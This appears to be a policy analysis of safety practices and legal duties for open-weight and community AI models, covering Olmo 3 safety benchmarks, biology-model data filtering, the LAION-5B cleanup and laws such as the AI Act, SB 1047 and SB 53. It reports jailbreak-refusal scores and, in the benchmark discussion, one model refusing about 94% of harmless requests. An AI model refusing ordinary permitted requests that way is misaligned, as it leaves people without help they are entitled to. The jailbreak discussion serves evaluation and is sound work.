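The two main kinds of Olmo 3 model are Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons first. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 86,000 safety prompts among the 2.25 million used in the first stage of post-training, just under 4%. They include plainly harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, and harmless requests that look suspicious. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 generated the example answers. In the second stage, which trains the model to favor better answers over worse ones, about 6% of the prompts concerned safety. The last stage, reinforcement learning, covered mathematics, coding, following instructions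 and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

Ai2 also makes WildGuard, an open moderation model that flags harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. Anyone who runs an open model can use it as a filter, and Ai2 uses it to score most of its own safety tests.

The scores below are Ai2's. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | Apertus 70B | K2-V2 70B |
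|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (HarmBench) | 73.5 | 89.7 | 96.0 | 84.4 | 99.7 |
| Refuses "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 20.2 | 54.7 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| Refuses disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 25.6 | 71.7 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 99.6 |
| Answers harmless requests that look suspicious (WildJailbreak) | 99.7 | 92.3 | 98.8 | 93.7 | 5.7 |
| Resists varied jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 80.8 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 81.2 | 90.7 |
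| Wrong answers on hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 34.8 | 32.7 | 33.5 | 44.2 | 35.6 |

A refusal rate means little by itself. K2-V2, a model from a university in Abu Dhabi, refused nearly every harmful request in one collection, but also about 94% of the harmless ones.

The first Think model was easy to misuse, since it refused only a fifth of the "Do Anything Now" prompts. Ai2 then extended the model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, and its safety scores rose sharply even though that stage had no safety category. The cause is unclear, so it would be risky for another project to expect the same effect.

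Ai2 had some advantage in these tests. It trained Olmo on material from the same collections as two of them, WildJailbreak and WildGuard, and did most of the marking with its own classifier. But Olmo 3.1 Instruct also beat Apertus on StrongReject, which Ai2 had kept out of development and marked with a different classifier. On direct HarmBench requests, both Ai2 and the Swiss team found fewer unsafe answers from OLMo 2 32B than from Apertus. The Swiss team's rates were 9.7% for OLMo 2 and 10.3% for Apertus, while Ai2's figures work out at 11.0% and 15.6%.

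Outsiders have also used the checkpoints Ai2 published from each training stage to examine how Olmo's safety changes during training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. On one test, SORRY-Bench, the raw model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the finished Instruct model 3.9% and the finished Think model 7.6%. The Instruct model's rate was 3.0% after the first stage of post-training, and the later stages, which aim mostly to make the model more capable, raised it slightly.

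Ai2's safety tests cover less than the number of scores suggests. Of the ten benchmarks in its safety suite, only WMDP directly measures dangerous knowledge. Olmo 3.1 Instruct answered about two-thirds of its questions correctly, and Apertus answered 56%. WMDP is multiple-choice, so these scores don't show whether either model could guide someone through a real attack. None of the ten benchmarks measures how a model behaves after someone retrains it.

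Most companies publish no more than this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released open-weight models in 2025. Six reported some selection of training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after hostile retraining, and none described a staged release. The study covers only what developers reported, so some may have done more.

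Ai2 has also paid outsiders to find flaws. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people tested an earlier OLMo model, and Ai2 gave cash rewards to those who showed that the model's documentation needed correcting. Few community projects could afford all this work. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

### What biology models leave out

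Some biology projects build models that learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. The best-known open example is Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute developed with several universities and Nvidia. It learned from about nine trillion DNA base pairs, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), and can write new DNA sequences.

Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, from the model's training data. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria, which may be useful as medicines, and scientists have since used the Evo models to design working examples. The exclusion therefore limited what the model can do but left it useful for some research on viruses.

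No AI safety law seems to have required this. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than 20 times the AI Act's usual threshold for general-purpose models. But the European Commission's rule of thumb also requires a model to generate language, images or video, so a model that generates DNA would normally fall outside it, even if its output could be dangerous.

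Leaving data out of training makes misuse harder but can't fully prevent it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* warns that people with the weights can recover a missing ability through further training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes testing for this rather than assuming the ability will stay missing, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines the same question for protein models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that some developers restrict who can use their biology tools. A project gives up that option when it publishes the weights.

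Evo 2 is unusual in having any safeguard. Epoch AI searched about 34,000 papers and identified 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had documented safeguards, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. General chatbots from large companies account for over half of the models with safeguards. Among the specialised biology models, only 1.4%, or about 17 models, had documented safeguards, and about six of those filtered their training data.

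Epoch AI used language models to extract most of this information. Its staff checked every safeguard the software found, but may have missed some that the software overlooked. A low percentage suggests that universities, which produce most of these models, rarely document any thought about misuse. It doesn't mean that hundreds of teams have been reckless, because many of the models do nothing obviously dangerous.

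In March 2024 a group of leading protein design researchers published voluntary commitments, including a promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is a sensible addition for open models because a supplier can refuse an order whichever model designed the sequence. But the promise binds only the people who sign it, and someone planning an attack wouldn't sign it.

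### What LAION could and couldn't undo

LAION is a German nonprofit that grew out of an online volunteer community. In 2022 it released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside experts confirmed more than 1,000 of them.

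LAION took the dataset down as the findings became public. It then worked with child-protection organisations, which supplied lists for identifying known abuse images, so nobody at LAION had to look at the pictures. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

The withdrawal stopped new downloads from LAION's own pages. But people had been downloading the original list for well over a year, and LAION had no way to delete their copies. It encouraged them to use the new version to clean those copies, which works only if they hear about it and make the effort.

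LAION published links rather than pictures, which made some of the harm easier to limit. When a website removes an illegal image, the link stops working in every copy of the list, including copies that LAION can't trace. That doesn't help with pictures that people have already downloaded to train their models.

Cleaning the dataset also doesn't change models already trained on the old version, such as the early versions of Stable Diffusion, and LAION couldn't withdraw those models because other organisations had trained and released them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material. The few thousand links in LAION-5B may have contributed little to this, since models can combine what they learned from separate, lawful images, and offenders also retrain models on their own material.

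Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was public. A company with a private image collection could have the same problem without any outsider noticing. Publishing the data helped expose the problem but also made it harder to correct. A volunteer project planning a similar dataset should ask child-protection groups to check it before release, because a mistake found then only causes a delay, while published data can't be recalled.

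### Developers who reject refusals

Some open developers think that training a model to refuse requests is a mistake. Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models by retraining other people's models, argued in a 2023 essay that people in different countries and political movements want different values, so one company's values shouldn't apply to everyone. He also argued that a novelist may need a model to describe a crime, that people should control the software that runs on their own computers, and that a developer who wants to add different values needs a model without somebody else's already built in.

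Nous Research, a company that began as a volunteer group, takes a similar view and designs its Hermes models to follow the user's wishes. It made a benchmark that gives models higher scores for answering requests that other models often refuse, except on a few subjects, such as harm to children, where refusing scores higher.

Hartford's last argument is a good one for research models. Ai2 released a set of models called RL-Zero, which skips the usual post-training so that scientists can study reinforcement learning by itself. The general-purpose version gave unsafe answers 55.7% of the time on SORRY-Bench, worse than the raw model's 39.0%. Publishing it for scientists is reasonable if it is clearly labelled. It would be a poor choice for a school's homework assistant, though, and a small organisation might not realise that.

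The other arguments are weaker when a model could help someone kill many people. Neither writing a novel nor respecting different cultures requires giving anyone a working protocol for making a pathogen. Hartford mostly objects to models that refuse to share information they learned in training. A project could accept those objections and still remove hazardous biology from the training data, although some people would call that censorship too.

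### What current releases publish

The table covers six releases or model families from 2025 and 2026. A dash means unconfirmed, not absent.

| Release | Training data | Safety tests | Dangerous-capability tests | Way to report flaws | Safety framework | How checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 (Ai2) | Published in full | Ten benchmarks | Multiple-choice questions | Bounty for an earlier model | — | Technical report; release post; record of the 2024 bounty |
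| Deep Ignorance models (EleutherAI) | Published, except removed documents | — | Biology questions, before and after retraining | Authors' email addresses | — | Research paper |
| Apertus (Swiss consortium) | Main datasets named | Several benchmarks, on the 2025 version | Brief manual checks, on the 2025 version | Contact in the data summary | Charter of values | Technical report; data summary |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | Summary | — | — | Foundation's address | — | Data summary |
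| Luciole (OpenLLM France) | Summary | — | — | — | — | AI Accountability Lab's list |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute) | Excluded viruses disclosed | Risk assessment before release | Yes | — | — | Epoch AI's survey; biorisk evaluation paper |

Open projects most often provide information about their training data, and Ai2 provides the most. *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects post announcing the release, lists the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs as part of it. Publishing this information suits these projects, which mostly want other people to be able to study and rebuild their work. EU law also encourages it, since it requires a data summary but no safety tests for models below the systemic-risk threshold.

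Four of the six releases are confirmed to have been tested for dangerous capabilities, but the tests vary greatly. Only EleutherAI's tests are known to include prolonged adversarial retraining, and its models were too weak to be of much use to anyone. Staff, money or a specialist partner probably explain much of the variation, as Tan and colleagues would expect, but six cases are too few to prove it.

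The column on reporting flaws sets a low bar, because it counts an author's email address as a reporting system. Linåker and colleagues say that feedback usually reaches open projects through GitHub, Hugging Face discussion pages, Discord or mailing lists. Those channels work for a broken file, but not for evidence that a model gives usable advice on a weapon. A project could take such evidence at a private address that somebody reads every day, which would cost almost nothing.

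None of the six projects is known to have a safety framework like the ones large companies publish. The closest is the Apertus Charter, which covers how the model should behave but not when the consortium should withhold it.

None of these projects is known to have used the *Deep Ignorance* filter on a flagship model either. Filtering would add little to the cost of pre-training. Projects would find it harder to decide how much legitimate biology material to lose and whether to keep the removed documents private. A project committed to publishing everything might not accept withholding them.

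## How else could the duties be assigned?

Lawmakers could assign safety duties in at least five other ways. They could apply the same rules to all equally capable models, exempt open and noncommercial work, create a lighter category for nonprofits, regulate the organisations that projects depend on, or have public bodies do some of the safety work. Existing laws contain parts of most of these options, and lawmakers could combine several of them. People disagree most about a broad exemption for open projects, which is easy to defend for today's community models but much harder to defend for a model that could help someone do serious harm.

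### The same duties for equally capable models

Duties could depend on what a model can do, regardless of who built it. The basic argument is that a usable recipe for a pathogen is dangerous whether it came from a nonprofit's model or a company's. Özcan and colleagues propose a version of this for open weights, in which developers would publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the developers can reduce the risks. They reject decisions based on "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure", and they include both open-source communities and companies among the builders who share this responsibility. They point out that one company can currently publish a model freely even if another would consider it too dangerous to release.

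The AI Act largely follows this approach above 10^25 FLOP. The American state laws don't, because most of their duties depend on revenue.

The main objection to identical duties is that they are much harder for small organisations to meet. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, raised this about a draft of the AI Act in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*. It accepted that the duties might be feasible for a developer with a "well-resourced compliance department" but considered them unrealistic for the independent researchers who share and improve thousands of open models.

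Legislators could keep the same safety standard but make it easier to meet. House Science Committee Democrats suggested something similar in a letter criticising California's SB 1047. They worried that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could influence regulators to protect their own position. They wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to meet the same requirements.

Equal duties also favour closed models, because only an open project has to show that its model will be acceptably safe after strangers have retrained it. Supporters of equal duties can fairly reply that the risks really do differ. But for a very capable model, an equal duty could amount to a ban on open release, at least until methods such as filtering the training data improve.

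### Exempting open and noncommercial work

Another answer is to leave open projects mostly alone and regulate whoever turns their models into products. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* argued for this in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. Hugging Face, LAION, GitHub, Creative Commons and Open Future also signed it. The signatories pointed to EU proposals on open-source software, which exempted noncommercial supply and made manufacturers responsible for any open-source code in their products.

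They also argued that openness helps people find problems. When the photo app Lensa produced sexualised pictures of women, a reporter searched the public LAION-5B dataset and found specific images that encouraged this behaviour. Outsiders could not have searched a private dataset.

The European Parliament's draft would have given every provider of a foundation model, roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose model, some duties that EleutherAI and its co-signatories thought volunteers couldn't meet:

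- **A quality management system.** They called this the biggest obstacle, because it normally requires a definite final product and dedicated staff who know both the law and the technology.
- **Independent auditors.** A project might have to pay specialists, even though outside experts can already examine an open model for free.
- **Logging energy and other resources.** Only the operator of the computing cluster can measure these accurately.
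- **Keeping documents for ten years.** An informal group, as EleutherAI was at first, may have nobody to do this.

As a compromise, one paper proposed two levels of duties. All foundation models on the market would need documentation, data governance and a risk assessment, while only commercially deployed models or those above some threshold would face the remaining duties. Even the lower level would rarely have applied to a community project, because the paper also asked lawmakers to declare that putting open components in a public repository doesn't count as placing them on the market.

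The final Act gave open developers much of what they wanted for models below 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, the Code of Practice brings back outside evaluation and ten years of record-keeping, so the practical objections still matter for any project that grows that large.

A broad exemption works poorly against deliberate misuse. A company that builds a medical chatbot can test the model and take responsibility for the product, but someone planning an attack won't carry out a risk assessment. The joint paper's reply in 2023 was that open models were primarily research artefacts, which people would adapt before using. That described Pythia well, but Apertus and OLMo now come in versions that can answer questions without further adaptation, so the reply is weaker.

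A broad exemption would also cover companies. The six organisations liked that the EU's software proposals let companies work on open code without taking on product duties. The same approach for AI would free Meta and DeepSeek from duties for many of their open releases. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to nonprofits and volunteers, but companies could then set up nonprofits to release their models.

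### The dispute over SB 1047

Open developers had a similar argument in California over SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to have a safety plan before training and a way to shut the model down.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that August. They objected to a rule requiring developers to identify tests that give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, especially because the rule also applied to versions of the model that other people made. They compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to assure the state that nobody would use it to write a ransom note.

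The comparison works for misuse in which the model adds little, since almost anyone can write a ransom note without help. But the comparison doesn't settle what to expect of the maker of a model that gives criminals skills they lack.

R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made the stronger claim that an earlier version of the bill would require developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. By August this was an exaggeration, since the bill's definition of reasonable assurance expressly did not require certainty. Legislators then weakened the standard to "reasonable care" and dropped the new state agency whose powers had also worried the three organisations. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm" the bill might do to open source.

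The most famous complaint about the bill was that its shutdown rule would have been impossible to obey if it covered copies on other people's computers. The final text covered only training runs and models still under the developer's control, so a project could have complied by stopping its own run and closing any service it operated. In his veto message, Newsom mostly criticised the bill for basing its rules on models' size and cost, with too little attention to how people used them.

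No community project was close to spending $100 million on training. The more realistic danger was that the risk of being sued would persuade companies to stop publishing model weights. Many community groups build on a company's open model, as SpeakLeash does with Mistral's, and they would have lost their starting point. This fear was reasonable, but because of the veto, nobody found out whether companies would have reacted that way.

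SB 53 became law the following year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as a pared-down successor:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Before training starts | Published framework, for large developers only |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Annual | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
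| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 also imposes no general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Open developers no longer have to give assurances about what strangers will do with their models, but California has less power to prevent a reckless release.

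### Free software and product liability

The EU's new product liability rules contain an exemption much like the one open developers want. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product, including software, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

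Suppose a company builds a health chatbot on a free model, and a defect in the model leads to advice that injures a patient. The company is liable as the chatbot's manufacturer. If the project released the model commercially, it could also be liable for supplying a defective component, and the patient could generally claim the full amount from either. A disclaimer in the model's licence wouldn't protect the project from the patient's claim. A very small commercial developer could, however, get the company to agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from it.

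If the model's release was noncommercial, the Directive leaves the company to compensate victims. This seems fair, because the company chose the model and profits from the chatbot. The rule doesn't help victims much if a criminal uses the model directly, since there may be no company to sue. They can still bring claims against the project under national negligence law, so the project isn't completely immune.

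It isn't certain how the Directive applies to a model by itself. Under recital 13, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, but source code alone is not a product. A model's weights are neither a complete system nor source code. A court would probably treat them as software or a component, because they determine what the finished product does.

The meaning of "commercial" matters here too. Under the next recital, nonprofits that supply free software normally aren't acting commercially, which is more lenient than the guidance on the AI Act. But IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. Apertus's download form, which asks for an email address, could therefore be a problem under this law as well. Apertus 1.5 came out before the new rules start to apply, so the question would first arise with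 a later version.

### A light category for nonprofit stewards

Many commercial products contain free code that nobody sells. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 software security law, therefore places duties on any "open-source software steward", an organisation that supports the continued development of such code, but these are lighter than a manufacturer's.

The reference page *Open-source software steward* reproduces Article 3(14) of the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines a steward as a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of specific free software intended for commercial activities and ensures "the viability of those products". In *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, Rybczynska (2025) lists foundations, nonprofits and companies as possible stewards, and acknowledges that many questions remain about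 their responsibilities.

A steward has three main duties:

- It must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the fixing of vulnerabilities.
- It must cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy if they ask for it with reasons.
- It must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as far as it takes part in development, and serious incidents that affect the systems it provides for developers.

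The European Commission confirms that stewards don't face administrative fines under the Cyber Resilience Act. The original text accidentally exposed them to the largest fines, up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) fixed this by changing one paragraph number. The AI Act has no such exemption for nonprofit providers.

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The article on stewards, like most of the Act, applies from 11 December 2027, so stewards' reporting duty apparently starts then.

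Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the Commission adopted in July 2026. Whoever publishes free software and has primary control over its development and releases is responsible for it. People who only contribute code aren't responsible. A company that sells one version of its software and gives away another is a steward for the free version, while an individual who does the same has no duties for the free version. These rules are clearer than the AI Act's reference to a "coordinator".

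### Would stewardship work for an AI model?

There seems to be no prominent proposal yet to copy the steward category for AI models. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act interacts with the AI Act. Under existing law, EleutherAI might become a steward for its software libraries because companies use them in commercial products, but that would not determine its duties for models.

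The lighter category would suit lasting organisations that support other people's work, such as EleutherAI and the Masakhane Research Foundation. The foundation that hosts RWKV might also qualify if it does enough to keep the project going. The category would do little for informal, temporary workshops such as BigScience, which wouldn't have qualified.

The bigger problem is cybersecurity law's heavy reliance on updates. When somebody finds a security flaw in a web server, the developers publish a patch, and most users want to install it because they could be the victims of an attack. The same process could work for some flaws in AI models. If a model leaked personal data, a hospital using it would want a fixed version, and a programmer would want a version that wrote more secure code.

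Updating a model would still be awkward. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. People who have fine-tuned the old version would also have to fine-tune and test the new one.

A dangerous capability differs from a software flaw because the user who wants it is the potential attacker. If a model can help someone make a weapon, that person will keep the old copy after a fix is published, so no policy on reporting and fixing flaws can solve the problem after release. A steward category for AI would need an extra duty to test models above a certain level of capability before publication, and someone would need the authority to cancel the release. For models well below that level, the software version of stewardship could work with few changes.

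Duties could still influence a steward without fines, because a steward that ignored the authorities could lose its funding and its partners' trust. The lack of fines is harder to justify if a steward knowingly publishes a dangerous model, since bad publicity afterwards wouldn't undo the release.

### Duties on hosts, funders and computing centres

Almost every large community model has depended on someone else's money or computers, and whoever supplied them could have attached safety conditions. The volunteer group wouldn't need a legal form for this to work, because the organisation that pays for or runs the computers already has one.

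Each kind of organisation could do a different job:

- **A computing centre** could count the operations in a large run and tell the project, or the authorities, when it was about to cross a threshold.
- **A funder** could require a named person with authority to stop the release, and pay for safety testing as part of the grant.
- **A repository** could ask who the provider is, link to the training-data summary and give people a private way to report a dangerous model.

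Funders in other fields already attach safety and ethics conditions to their grants. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, have long required institutions that receive their money for genetic engineering to have a biosafety committee. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI. A requirement to test for dangerous capabilities would be a more specific condition of the same kind.

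SB 1047 would also have made operators of large clusters identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. SB 53 left out this requirement. Such checks would be easy for a national supercomputing centre, which already reviews applications, but more intrusive for a commercial cloud service.

Repositories currently have fairly limited duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, merely hosting free software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it on the market. The EU's general rules for online platforms require hosts to let people report illegal content, but a set of weights isn't illegal just because someone could misuse it.

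Giving these duties to model hosts and computing centres could turn a few organisations into private regulators. Hugging Face might remove lawful research models to avoid trouble, and a supercomputing centre may not know enough biology to judge a model's risks. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by limiting these organisations to factual checks, such as whether a named provider exists and has done the required tests. Determined developers could still publish weights elsewhere or train on donated computers, but most community projects want public funding and a well-known place to publish.

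### Public testing and public developers

Many of the duties that volunteers struggle with require specialists for a short time, and a public testing service could provide those specialists. EleutherAI's work with the UK's AI Security Institute shows that a nonprofit and a government body can share this kind of work, and the AI Office can already help small providers find evaluators. Community projects can also contribute tools, such as the widely used one EleutherAI maintains for running tests on language models in the same way each time.

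The Cyber Resilience Act lets the Commission create voluntary security checks for free software. Manufacturers that use the software, or public authorities, could request and finance these checks. A similar scheme for AI could let companies that had built products on Apertus share the cost of testing it. The Act also provides a helpdesk for reporting incidents, aimed especially at small manufacturers. Under the Act, sending a notification doesn't by itself increase the sender's liability. Volunteers might be more willing to report a problem with a model if they had the same help and protection.

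A testing service would need enough staff to examine models quickly, because a project could lose its funding or its slot on a supercomputer if it had to wait three months. The service would also need to keep dangerous findings private. Its approval could give users too much confidence, because a test shows only what the examiners found with their methods, and someone else may later get the model to do more.

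Tan and colleagues go further and want public institutions to develop, host and maintain models themselves. They argue that open projects need public money for the whole life of a model, including after its first training run. A national laboratory or university would also solve several legal problems, since it has employees and an address and will probably still exist in ten years. Some of them work for LAION, AI Sweden and other organisations that could benefit from such funding, but their point about continuity is good.

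Public money has not so far produced a frontier model. Tan and colleagues say that Europe split its resources among projects for different languages, so none had enough computing power to reach the frontier. More recent projects, such as OpenEuroLLM, aim to cover many languages together. If governments succeed in pooling their computing power, the resulting model is more likely to cross 10^25 FLOP and trigger the AI Act's heaviest duties, so governments would need to fund safety staff as well as GPUs.

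Governments also have their own interests. A ministry that has promised a national model by a certain date may not want its own testing institute to delay it. Public developers would need outside evaluators, as companies do.

### What divides the two sides

People who want equal duties tend to expect community models to become dangerous, while supporters of an exemption tend to expect them to stay well behind the leading models. In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face predicted that startups, researchers and universities would probably soon pass SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. More than two years later, the larger Apertus 1.5 model has used less than 8% of that amount. Community language models have mostly stayed further behind than their supporters expected.

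If community models continue to lag behind the most capable models, duties that start at a high level of capability won't apply to them, so community projects won't need an exemption. If community models catch up, there is much more reason to test them. Both possibilities favour a threshold based on capability, provided that lawmakers keep it up to date.

Community models generally lag behind closed ones, but Tan and colleagues report that several community-built image and audio models matched or beat similar closed models when they came out. Specialised biology models may also be dangerous with far less training than a frontier chatbot. Being behind also doesn't make a model safe. A 2024 Epoch AI estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. A community model could gain the same abilities after the leading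 models had moved on, while those abilities were still dangerous.

The two sides also disagree about how much harm one more open release adds. If anyone can already download a better model from DeepSeek, a criminal gains little from a university's weaker one. This argument is strong when applied to most current community models. But every developer can make the same argument, and a series of small improvements can add up to a large one for which nobody takes responsibility.

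The clearest evidence of harm from open models concerns synthetic images of child abuse. There is much less evidence for attacks that kill many people. Özcan and colleagues accept that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, but they warn against treating this as proof of safety. Their warning is reasonable because a model could become capable of helping with such an attack before anyone attempts one.

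The evidence on compliance costs is mostly prediction. In *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*, the Open Source Initiative warned that even the Linux Foundation would need "a whole new operating unit" if an earlier draft of the law covered it. The foundations then helped win changes, and Alden (2025), in *Open source and the Cyber Resilience Act*, reports that open-source projects generally have minimal requirements under the final law. The warning may have been right about the draft, but the draft changed before anyone could test the prediction.

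Community projects seem able to meet the AI Act's lighter duties. SpeakLeash and several public projects have published training-data summaries, and no community project is known to have closed because of these duties. However, projects that never started because people feared the law would be hard to find. It is also unclear whether community projects could meet the heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, since none is known to have faced them.

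Those duties could be cheap for a company but more than a consortium can afford. A modern GPU performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second when training a large model, so a 10^25 FLOP training run takes roughly 7 million GPU-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Five safety specialists at $200,000 each would add $1 million, or about 7%. A company can pay for both from the same budget, but a consortium that received its computing as a grant can't turn GPU-hours into salaries and may not have $1 million in cash.
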